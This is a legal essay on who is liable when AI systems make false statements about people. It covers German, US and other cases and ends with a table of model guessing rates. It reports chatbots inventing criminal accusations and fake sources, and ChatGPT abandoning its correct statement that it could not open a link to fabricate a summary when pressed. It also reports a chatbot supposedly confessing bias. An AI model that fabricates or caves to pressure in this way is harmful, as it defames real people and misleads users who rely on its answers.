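The judges first pointed out that, in the overviews, Google's AI had answered the query, summarised the material in its own words and arranged it under headings that none of the linked pages used. They also relied on Google having chosen to introduce the AI and having sole influence over the algorithms. They gave most weight to claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the claim that the publishers were connected with the dubious companies.

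Google's influence over the algorithms can't alone have made the overviews its own statements. Google also controls the algorithms that rank its search results, but the Federal Court does not treat the linked pages as Google's statements. The overviews differed mainly because nobody else had written them.

For the same reason, the judges refused to apply the 2018 ruling on search results. Google cannot easily check a stranger's web page, but it can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone. Overviews are also not essential, since people can find their way around the internet with links alone. Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence for this. The judges also thought an overview went well beyond the suggested search terms in the autocomplete ruling, because it gives the user an answer rather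 than a question.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement on its own, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if everyone had to check all the links. They found nothing in the overview's text to indicate that it might be unreliable. According to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, overviews now end with a small grey note that AI responses may include mistakes, but the judgment doesn't make clear whether the note was there at the time. The law firm doubts that such an inconspicuous note would be enough.

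The judges' last reason was that the victims could otherwise be left without legal protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, nobody would have to remove one that takes some investigation to detect. For example, Google said in its defence that it couldn't tell whether the publishers were connected with the other companies. This gap in protection differs from the philosophers' responsibility gap, and a court can close it by ordering someone to stop making the claims, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

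It is less clear whether Google would have been liable if nobody had complained. The judges wrote that one might consider requiring a check only after a warning, but that the publishers had warned Google twice. They also denied Google the protection of the notice-and-takedown procedure, under which a service is liable only if it fails to act on a complaint. TCI Rechtsanwälte take this as a rejection of the procedure for overviews, and ask how Google is supposed to prevent false statements that nobody has reported. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) puts more emphasis on what Google must do after a complaint, which it says may matter more for search engines than whose statement an overview is.

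### A statement that nobody meant

The AI's lack of understanding was irrelevant to most of the case because an order to stop requires no fault, and because judges interpret a statement as an unbiased and reasonable audience would, whatever the speaker intended. A sentence that nobody meant can therefore have a definite legal meaning. The customer in the builder's case took the chatbot's reply to mean that the builder had a conviction for fraud, as any reasonable reader would have.

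The same approach limited what the publishers could win. They wanted the judges to ban the allegation that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, but neither overview contained it. At most, readers might have inferred it. The judges said that an implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and readers cannot avoid inferring it. This would matter to the careful directory whose chatbot told a customer that it wasn't permitted to discuss a builder's criminal record. Many readers would suspect a conviction, but they could read the reply without concluding that there is one.

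At one point, though, the absence of a mind behind the words counted against Google. The judges classed the phrase about being known for dubious business practices as an opinion, because fact and evaluation were inseparable in it. German law protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions, so they had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. They gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it was not any person's conviction. In their view, Google offered the overviews mainly as a business activity, and only secondarily, if at all, to take part in public debate.

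This directly but narrowly supports the idea that a deployer is accountable for more when its model has no beliefs. The judges also relied on the opinion's false factual basis, which might have been enough without the point about algorithms. The builder would gain little from their reasoning, since the accusation against him is a plain statement of fact, and false statements of fact get hardly any protection in Germany even when the person making them believes them.

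### Google's case

Google said that it disagreed with the ruling and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews work. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google did not explain how to distinguish the two.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin regional court reached a decision more favourable to Google. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews that named its brands and directed users to sellers of cheaper imitations. The judges held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), they thought a reasonably observant user would recognise the overview as a way of presenting search results, especially as each statement linked to a matching result and Google does not sell perfume. The Decoder calls this the opposite conclusion,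 but SKW Schwarz considers the two decisions compatible. This seems right, because the Berlin overviews largely stayed within their sources and the legal question was about trademarks, whereas a company can display a false statement about someone without advertising anything.

Grünecker argue that the Berlin approach fits AI search better. Search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically, and an overview depends on the user's query and other people's pages as well as on the model. If providers had to answer for every overview as its author, they might suppress too much. TCI Rechtsanwälte, who otherwise agree with the Munich judges, give the example of someone who asks Google whether a suspicious email is a fraud. An AI that never wrote anything negative about anyone would be useless to that person.

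On appeal, Google could also exploit a difficulty in the Munich reasoning. If an overview is Google's own statement because it departs from its sources, then some overviews will be Google's statements and others mere summaries, and Google will not know which until it checks them. A court could accept this and hold a provider liable as author only for claims that the sources don't support. Under that rule, the publishers would still have won on the connection with the dubious companies. But the Munich judges also attributed to Google some claims that may have come from customer reviews, because the overview had reworded them. On that view, even a fairly faithful paraphrase of someone else's accusation could be the provider's own statement.

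The judgment is also only a preliminary injunction from a regional court. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported in June that the judgment was not yet final and that Google would appeal. Google had a month to appeal to the Higher Regional Court, and TCI Rechtsanwälte write that it is not known whether Google did. Unless Google accepts the injunction as a final settlement, a court would have to examine the dispute in full in separate proceedings.

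### Grok in Hamburg

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result eight months earlier with much less argument. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025 it posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the claim that much of its money came from the federal government. Campact said it received no government money, directly or indirectly, and asked the court to prohibit the claim.

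In LG Hamburg (2025), the judges granted a preliminary injunction against xAI without an oral hearing. They held that xAI was responsible for the Grok account as its operator, and that it had in any case adopted Grok's claim by presenting it on the account. They also rejected the idea that users would discount a statement because an AI had written it. Grok's own posts described its answers as based on facts, which in the judges' view made users take them more seriously.

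The Hamburg court's reason is simpler than the Munich court's and could apply more widely, because it depends on whose account displays the text and doesn't mention algorithms. But the court explained it in only a few sentences, and xAI, though given a chance to respond, submitted nothing on whether the claim was true. The order is therefore weak evidence of what a court would decide if a company contested the point properly.

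### Section 230 in the United States

An American builder might fail at this stage even if the directory clearly communicated the accusation. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by *another* "information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone wholly or partly responsible for creating or developing the information. It therefore protects a forum when a user posts a libel, but not when the forum's own staff write one.

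Section 230's protection has covered some automated mistakes. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched Google for his own name and found a result that seemed to connect him with a case of indecency with a child. The text came from a list of Texas court decisions in which his unrelated case followed that one, and the snippet showed parts of both. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had made only automated editorial changes to someone else's text.

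The law is harder to apply to generated text. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. No other person supplied the claim that the builder had a conviction, so whoever is responsible for inventing it seems to have contributed everything that makes it unlawful. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI can do more than select or digest other people's content, and that the content it creates that way would not be protected. People who read the protection more broadly reply that a model's words derive from text other people wrote, and that the user's question prompts the answer. Their argument is much stronger when an overview accurately summarises a libellous web page than when an accusation has no source. OpenAI's victory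 in *Walters* does not help settle this, because the judge decided the case on other grounds.

Unlike a company using its own model, the directory could argue that the developer is the other information content provider, since the developer's model composed the sentence and the directory only displayed it. But several companies can each be partly responsible for creating the same text. The directory wrote the chatbot's instructions, supplied the listings and had the model answer questions about builders, and a court would have to ask whether any of this contributed to the falsehood. An instruction to always give a definite answer about a builder's honesty might well have contributed, whereas an instruction never to mention criminal records would be evidence that the directory did not contribute. If the directory's argument succeeded, the builder could still sue the developer, which would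 have a much weaker claim to be merely displaying someone else's words.

### A deployer that does not control the model

Google and xAI both run their own models, so the Munich and Hamburg rulings don't directly settle the directory's position. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes from the German cases that when any company places a generative system between itself and the public, the system's statements are now the company's own. He also writes that the Munich court made control the deciding factor. Google meets both conditions, but the directory has placed such a system before the public without controlling the model.

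The Hamm judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW won against Aesthetify, is relevant because Aesthetify said an outside firm had developed and trained the chatbot. The judges considered whether Aesthetify controlled what the chatbot told customers. After the complaint, Aesthetify had an instruction added so that the chatbot would respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from its answers. The judges took this as proof that the company had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated, and they called the chatbot a technical means that the company used to talk to its customers. It didn't matter that nobody could trace how the chatbot arrived at a particular answer.

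The Hamm judges relied on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court had treated contracts from an automatic document generator as the conduct of the company behind it. The generator assembled passages that people had written in advance, and the judges acknowledged that the chatbot might not work that way. They considered the difference unimportant because in both cases the company had decided to use the software and no human took part in the individual answer. DLA Piper sees the Hamm ruling and the Canadian decision on Air Canada's chatbot as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

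The directory could add the same kind of instruction and filter for "fraud" and "conviction", so it has the control that mattered in Hamm. The parallel is imperfect because the Hamm judges applied an unfair competition statute that also attributes contractors' acts to the company, and a developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses is not obviously acting on the directory's behalf.

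Most of the Munich judges' other reasons also apply to the directory. Its chatbot composes an answer in new words, and no source contains the accusation. People could look up builders in the directory without a chatbot even more easily than they could search the web without overviews. A reasonable customer reading the reply on the directory's website will tend to take it as the directory's answer, and may not know that another company's model produced it. The directory could weaken that impression by displaying the developer's name, though a small logo would hardly make clear that the directory takes no responsibility for the answer.

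Two of the reasons fit less well. The Munich judges assumed that Google could compare an overview with the web pages behind it. If the directory's model draws on its training, there may be no page to compare. The directory would have to check the reply against its own records and withhold anything they don't support. That is easier for a criminal conviction than for a remark about workmanship. The argument from a gap in protection is also weaker, because the builder might sue the developer instead. But the developer could argue that it never offered information about local builders and had no say in the directory's instructions. If courts accepted that argument and also excused the directory for not controlling the model, the builder would be as unprotected as the publishers would have been.

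A German court would probably treat the reply as the directory's own statement and order it to stop. The builder might also have a claim under data-protection law, which the Munich judges ruled out for the publishers because they are companies, not natural persons. An order against the directory would not compensate the builder for the lost job. It also would not bind the developer's other customers, so a chatbot on another website might produce the same false claim about a conviction.

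## Defamation: how readers take the output and what its provider knew

In the United States, the builder would have to prove that the directory published the accusation, that a reasonable reader would take the chatbot's reply as a statement of fact, and that the directory was at fault. Companies warn readers that the model lacks understanding, and argue that people who know how chatbots work don't take their output as fact. To decide fault, a court needs to find out what the defendant knew, and if the model knows nothing, the court can only ask what the people around it knew.

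Stronger warnings that a chatbot makes things up give readers less reason to believe it, but they also make it harder for the company to claim that it didn't know about the problem. OpenAI nevertheless won on both points in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia judge decided in May 2025.

### What ChatGPT told the journalist

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun website called AmmoLand, was looking into a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, accused Washington State's attorney general of political harassment. According to Loeb & Loeb, Riehl already had the complaint, and ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts he pasted in. When he then gave it a link to the document, it replied that it had no internet connection and couldn't retrieve documents. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary saying that the foundation's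 treasurer, whom it named as Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement.

According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Walters, a radio host, was not a party to the lawsuit Riehl asked ChatGPT about, and the complaint never mentioned him. ChatGPT's first answer about the link was correct, but it changed that answer when Riehl persisted. Riehl had seen it give "flat-out fictional responses" before, and within an hour and a half he confirmed that this was another. He never published the story, so Walters was suing over output seen by one sceptical reader.

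### Three grounds for judgment

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning she found that the evidence left nothing for a trial to decide. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff", so Cason first asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have thought. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. OpenAI had also warned users that, given "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", the output might not accurately reflect real people or facts. Riehl had not believed the answer. Because Cason relied on what one well-informed reader knew about one answer, she did not need to accept that a chatbot's output can never be a factual assertion.

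The judge found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. She also held that Walters, whose programme reaches a large audience, was a public figure at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. Because he had not proved negligence, he could not meet this higher standard.

Finally, Walters had testified that the output had not harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before such damages can be awarded.

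Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reasonably thinks the case was so weak that we can learn only a little from it. Few claimants will have both a reader who disbelieved the statement and no losses, and the builder has neither problem.

### Why knowing that a model errs is not negligence

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that this standard would amount to strict liability, because a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every mistake, however careful the developer was. Walters had also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations, and Walters didn't call anyone to contradict him.

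The judge's reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes. Newspaper editors know that some of next year's articles will contain errors, but that does not make publishing a newspaper negligent. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution bars states from making publishers and broadcasters liable for defamation without fault, even towards private people. That rule applies at least to matters of public concern.

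But an editor who knows that her paper makes mistakes still has to do something about them. Walters chose too broad a target by attacking the decision to release ChatGPT. He might have argued instead that a careful company would have prevented ChatGPT from summarising a document right after displaying a message that it couldn't open the file. OpenAI could have answered this narrower claim by showing that the precaution was impractical in 2023 or would have ruined too many good answers. Cason's reasoning doesn't rule out such a claim, provided that the claimant brings evidence.

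Another difficulty, according to Goldman, is that if courts measure care by industry practice, the leading company more or less sets its own standard, while smaller companies may struggle to meet it. He adds that it is expensive to argue in court about what the industry is and what its standards are. So the directory could be held to the practices of much richer companies, and the builder would have to pay an expert.

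### A warning on every answer

Cason's judgment also seems to reward a company for calling its own product unreliable. A newspaper that printed "some of our stories are invented" at the foot of each page would hardly expect to escape libel suits. Goldman likewise says that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this whole kind of litigation is moot.

Older law gives the objection some support. In the United States, someone who repeats a damaging rumour is generally liable for it even if he labels it as a rumour. The law professor Eugene Volokh draws on that rule in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an article on libel by AI, and notes that companies promote these programs as useful sources of information. That promotion makes it harder for a company to argue that no reasonable person would rely on its program's answers.

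A general warning also doesn't help a customer tell whether a particular answer is true, because it accompanies true and false answers alike. But what ChatGPT told Riehl about the link gave him a specific reason to distrust the summary that followed, which made it better evidence for OpenAI than anything in its terms of use.

Even a warning that readers take seriously may not prevent the harm. Suppose a customer is choosing between two equally good builders, and she reads in a chatbot's answer that one of them has a conviction for fraud. She remembers the disclaimer and thinks there is only a one in ten chance that this is true. It still makes sense for her to hire the other builder, who is just as good. The accused builder then loses the job even though she doesn't believe the accusation.

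A commentary from the think tank AEI (2025) calls the judgment sound policy because it encourages companies both to warn users repeatedly and to work on reducing errors. This argument is convincing for the part of the judgment on fault, where Cason counted OpenAI's warnings together with its research. It is much less convincing for the part on readers. If a warning alone stopped the output from being a factual statement, a company could win by issuing warnings, which are far cheaper than research, without improving its model at all.

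Other American judges have so far declined to settle the question early. James Keene, a self-described former FBI operative, sued Google in Illinois because its AI Overviews allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google told the judge in January 2026 that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the overviews as fact. In September the judge let part of the case proceed and, according to Bot Mutiny, treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed question. Google had made the same argument to a Delaware court in a suit brought by the activist Robby Starbuck.

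### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

In the Delaware opinion of 24 July 2026, Judge Adams assumes that Starbuck's allegations are true, as a court must when a defendant asks it to dismiss a case before any evidence is presented.

On that account, Starbuck learned in December 2023 that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a well-known white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained in a public post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they corresponded by email. After he posted again in February 2024, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

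He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools generated after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims of a criminal conviction for assault, accusations of sexual assault by several women, and a shooting that ended in a guilty plea. Four place him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says all of this is false and that the tools also cited made-up sources. Google does not contend that any of it is true.

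Google argued that the complaint didn't show who had read the statements. In response, Starbuck relied partly on output from the AI, which he says stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust this output while claiming that the AI constantly produced false statements about him. Adams replied that to disregard the output, the court would have to infer that the AI's statements were never true, when the program might have tracked its users and counted correctly. Starbuck had also described two people who approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI.

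The chatbot's seven-digit figure is probably very weak evidence. A chatbot normally has access only to its instructions, the current conversation and whatever its operator lets it look up. Unless Google had connected this one to records of other people's conversations, it had no data to count, and a language model might produce such a precise figure simply because someone asked for a number.

The disclaimers did not help Google either. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention them, and Adams would not assume what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Adams distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled in that case after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams also noted that Delaware law doesn't require the reader to have believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief, which helped OpenAI in Georgia, would count for less in Delaware.

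### The chatbot as a witness against its maker

For the motion, both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he needs to prove actual malice. The chatbot's supposed confession that it was engineered to be politically biased would show malice only if the chatbot could examine its own programming, found there that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately.

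Judge Adams called the theory sensational, a word that Calvert (2026) takes up in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but refused to dismiss it, largely for procedural reasons. In Delaware a complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, which is close to merely possible. Federal courts set a higher bar and require the claim to be plausible. The judge also had to draw every reasonable inference in Starbuck's favour, and so could not assume that he had used leading questions to get the chatbot's confession. The court did not yet have any evidence about what Google's AI can do.

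So Adams made no finding that the chatbot understands itself, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. A model can repeat instructions in its prompt, and it may have been trained on news articles about its maker, but it doesn't ordinarily have access to the emails in which engineers discussed its design. If a user spends a long conversation accusing a chatbot of bias, a confession also becomes a likely continuation. Starbuck can consistently call the chatbot unreliable and rely on its confession, since an unreliable source is sometimes right. But he needs an independent reason to believe this statement, such as a document from Google that matches it.

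Starbuck says that the model understands a good deal, and he uses this to prove that the people who made it had bad intent. Deployers normally argue the reverse, that there was no bad intent because the model understands nothing. Even if Starbuck's theory failed because the chatbot knows nothing about its design, Google's people might still have known that its statements were false.

The judge also mentioned the invented sources, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. This reasoning doesn't transfer well from people to models. A reporter who makes up an article must know he did, so the fabrication is evidence of his knowledge. A language model can make up an article without anyone knowing it. At most, if Google's staff had seen a long series of fabrications, that would show they knew how the product behaved.

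### Bringing knowledge home

The stronger part of Starbuck's case is that he told Google, but telling a large company something does not mean that the company knew it in the sense libel law requires. The Supreme Court addressed this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which created the actual malice rule. The newspaper had printed an advertisement by civil rights supporters that contained several errors. Articles in the newspaper's own files contradicted the advertisement, but the staff who accepted it hadn't checked them. The court held that the files did not show that the newspaper knew of the errors, because a claimant must prove that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

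A model is in some ways like those files, because under the present rule the information in it does not by itself show what the defendant knew. Suppose the developer's training text included a page showing that the builder had a clean record, and researchers could find a trace of that page inside the model. That would not show that anyone at the developer or the directory knew the accusation was false. The same would be true of an internal signal that the model's answer was unsupported, unless somebody responsible for the chatbot saw that signal.

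This creates the danger that led Ayres and Balkin to propose objective standards. But for public figures, the actual malice rule comes from the Constitution, so a state can't simply replace it. The difficulty is smaller for private people, who usually need to prove only negligence.

Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers who control its AI's output. Adams was not convinced that the lawyers had no responsibility for policing that output, observing that creating and managing such tools is a team effort. The letters might also have listed the same falsehoods that Starbuck later sued over, and the right people might have read them and done nothing. The court didn't have the letters, so it couldn't check what they listed. At trial, Starbuck would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence what particular people knew.

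The ruling only lets the case proceed, and there appears to be no later decision in it. The summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, in which Volokh discusses the case with the law professor Jane Bambauer, refers to Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules". A case that survives this stage can still fail, as *Walters* did. Cason refused to dismiss that case in January 2024, without a detailed explanation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. Sixteen months later, with the evidence in, she ruled for OpenAI.

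### Volokh on notice

Volokh made two proposals in *Large Libel Models?* that fit a publisher whose software has no state of mind. One applies once someone tells a company that its program is producing a particular false and damaging claim about him, because the company's people then know about it. If they take no reasonable steps to block the claim and the program repeats it, a court could find actual malice. The court would need no theory about the model's state of mind, and the proposal would apply to both public figures and private people.

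The practical objection is that a company cannot delete a falsehood from a language model as it would a stored sentence, because the model composes each answer afresh and may reword the falsehood or replace it with a new one. Keene's amended complaint, as Bot Mutiny describes it, includes examples of both problems. He complained to Google in May 2025 about the life sentence, and says that Google apologised privately for an unknown error. In June 2026 an overview allegedly repeated that he was serving life without parole. If that is true, Google seems to have failed to block a claim it already knew about. But he also objects to a September 2026 overview that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and it is much less clear that a complaint about murders gives a company knowledge of that claim.

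Companies can avoid the problem by blocking a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had complained that ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name works, but it also affects everyone else called Brian Hood and hides true information about the mayor.

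Complaints can also be wrong, or only half right. The entrepreneur Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X after their AI tools allegedly said that a federal court had found him responsible for deceiving investors. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register an offering, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. He says that the false answers continued after he told the companies. A filter that removed every statement linking Grybniak to fraud would also remove the true statement that the commission accused him. People with real convictions would also have reason to complain. Volokh's rule is therefore easiest to defend when the company can check the claim quickly, for example when its chatbot quotes an article that doesn't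 exist.

The rule also does nothing about the first false statement, or for victims who never find out. The builder didn't hear of the accusation until weeks after he had lost the job.

### Volokh on negligent design

His other proposal is for private people, who can sue without first warning the company. A court would treat careless software design much as it treats careless machine design, and ask whether the company could reasonably have built in a safeguard. In one of his examples, a program puts words in quotation marks, and the company could have the software check whether the quotation appears anywhere before showing it to the user.

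In a libel case against a human reporter, a court assessing negligence asks what care she took over the story in question. Nobody takes care over an individual chatbot answer, so if that were the only question, either every company would be negligent or none would. Asking about the chatbot's design instead lets the court examine decisions that people made. Evidence of this kind was missing in *Walters*.

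One objection is that judges and juries would be redesigning complicated software with hindsight. After a false accusation, they could easily describe a filter that would have caught it, without knowing how many true and useful answers the same filter would have blocked. Another objection, based on free speech, is that companies afraid of liability for every design a jury might later call careless may stop their chatbots from saying anything critical about anyone, including real fraudsters. Both objections are stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for the directory, whose customers would lose little if its chatbot about local builders refused to discuss criminal records and sent them to the courts' own website.

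### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric's suit against Google is the case most likely to test these ideas for a private claimant. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes it as considerably stronger than some earlier cases, partly because the solar company appears to have evidence of real losses. For example, according to the complaint, a customer contacted the company on 5 March 2025 about what he had read on Google, and cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive assured him it was false.

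The complaint also says that Google's overview cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation. Links to sources probably make readers more willing to believe a statement, so they weigh against the argument that a general disclaimer gives readers reason not to.

So far the courts appear to have ruled only on where the case should be heard, not on whether Google defamed the company. The company sued in a Minnesota state court and, in a letter served with the complaint in March 2025, put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court in June, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had missed the thirty-day deadline, which began with the letter, and sent the case back to state court.

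### The builder before he complains

Unlike Riehl, the customer who asked about the builder had no court documents in front of her. She asked the chatbot because she didn't know the answer, and she had probably never seen the developer's terms of use. The directory presents itself as a source of information about builders, and a small note that AI can make mistakes would not identify this sentence as one. A court would probably find that a reasonable reader could take the reply as fact. The directory would have a stronger defense if the chatbot had said, just before the accusation, that it had no access to criminal records.

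The builder would then have to prove negligence. Judging by *Walters*, he couldn't do this just by showing that the directory knew chatbots hallucinate. He would need evidence that a careful business of this kind would have done something else, such as blocking the subject, and that this would have stopped the accusation. The directory would need evidence of its own care and couldn't just rely on OpenAI's defence, because a developer's efforts to reduce hallucinations are evidence only of the developer's care.

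The directory might say that it relied on a reputable supplier. American courts have long accepted this defense from newspapers, so a local paper isn't negligent for printing a news agency's story that it had no reason to doubt. But a news agency vouches for its reports, while a model's developer typically warns customers that the output may be false. That disclaimer might protect the developer in its own case, but it would be evidence against the directory because it gave the directory a reason to check. AEI's commentary describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a newspaper prints a chatbot's libel and is easier to sue successfully than the chatbot's maker.

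The builder may find it easier than Walters to get presumed damages, which a court awards without proof of a particular loss. Cason held that Walters would need to show actual malice to get them, because the accusation concerned a public matter. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting agency wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont construction firm had filed for bankruptcy. A seventeen-year-old whom the agency paid to read court filings had attributed a former employee's bankruptcy to the firm. The Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A chatbot's reply to one customer about one tradesman looks similar, though a court might think the public has more interest in a fraud conviction than in a bankruptcy.

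### The builder after he complains

Suppose the builder now emails the directory proof of his clean record, and a month later the chatbot repeats the accusation to another customer. The directory already knew that chatbots invent things, and from his email it also knows that this accusation is false. If the person who read the email also writes the chatbot's instructions, as may well be the case at a small company, the builder will have little trouble showing that someone responsible for the chatbot knew. At a larger directory, the email might sit in a complaints inbox that nobody responsible for the chatbot reads. That would make actual malice harder to prove, but a company that gives people no working way to report false accusations could be accused of negligence.

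The staff's response would matter too. Doing nothing would look at least reckless. But if they blocked the accusation and tested the chatbot with a range of questions about the builder, it would be hard to argue that they didn't care whether the accusation was true, even if they missed an unusual phrasing.

The model doesn't learn from the builder's complaint, and the developer's staff don't know about it unless someone tells them. The directory's staff would be equally unaware if the builder had written only to the developer. He would be wise to write to both companies and keep copies.

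## Product liability: defects judged without a state of mind

None of this correspondence would matter much in a product liability case. The court examines the product, and a manufacturer can lose even if its staff took every care and had never heard of the problem. Whether the product understands anything is also irrelevant. A ladder understands nothing, but its manufacturer is still liable when a badly made one collapses.

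This makes product liability the strongest legal ground for shifting responsibility to developers. A developer that has never heard of the builder can credibly deny knowing that the accusation was false, but that doesn't answer a claim that its model's design is defective, because the developer chose the design. The directory can add instructions and filters, but it can't redesign the model.

The main limitation is that the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many US courts follow, imposes strict liability only for physical harm to people or their property. A lost job and a damaged reputation are not physical harm, so a second hypothetical case is useful here. A customer asks the directory's chatbot whether she can take out the wall between her kitchen and dining room. The chatbot replies that the wall is not load-bearing, although it has no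 information about her house. She knocks the wall down, and part of the ceiling falls on her.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts usually distinguish three kinds of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked rung on one ladder out of thousands.
- A *design defect* makes every item dangerous, such as a ladder too narrow to stand steadily.
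- A *warning defect* is a lack of instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe.

Hallucinations are hard to treat as manufacturing defects. The copy of the model that advised the customer is identical to every other copy, and it produced the sentence about the wall by the same process as its correct answers. She could argue that the answer departed from the developer's plan because the developer intended true answers, but by that reasoning every ladder collapse would count as a manufacturing defect, since no manufacturer intends its ladders to collapse.

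A warning claim is more promising. The developer could have told the directory not to use the model for structural advice, and the directory could have told its customers to consult an engineer. She would have to show that she would have acted on such a warning, and explain why a general notice that AI makes mistakes wasn't enough. The larger question is whether the companies should have built a safer product instead of warning people about this one.

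### Two tests for a design

Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT fails this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Because the test depends on what ordinary people expect, hallucinations may stop counting as a defect as more people learn that chatbots make things up. A company could therefore benefit from saying that its model doesn't understand what it writes. But a directory that advertises expert answers about building work raises people's expectations.

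The *risk-utility* test compares the design with alternatives. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. As a rough formula, the alternative is reasonable if:

harm avoided > value of useful answers lost + cost of the change

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the chatbot answers 100,000 questions about building work a year and gets 200 of them dangerously wrong. Most of these wrong answers do no damage, and the average harm across all 200 is $1,000. A more cautious version would make only 50 such mistakes, avoiding $150,000 of harm. It would cost $50,000 to build, and would also decline 4,000 questions that the present version answers correctly. If customers value each of those answers at $5, the total cost is $70,000 and the change is worth making. If it declined 30,000 of these questions instead, the total cost would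 be $200,000 and the present design would pass.

This is close to negligence, since both depend on which precautions were worth taking, but in practice the claimant can focus on the product and needn't show who at the company should have done what. In California she may use either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once she shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The defendant in a California design case would therefore have to supply much of the kind of evidence that Walters failed to bring in Georgia.

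### How often models guess

A claimant looking for a safer alternative might begin with published comparisons of models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The firm calls this the "hallucination rate". It published the first of these figures in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026):

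| Model | Company | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

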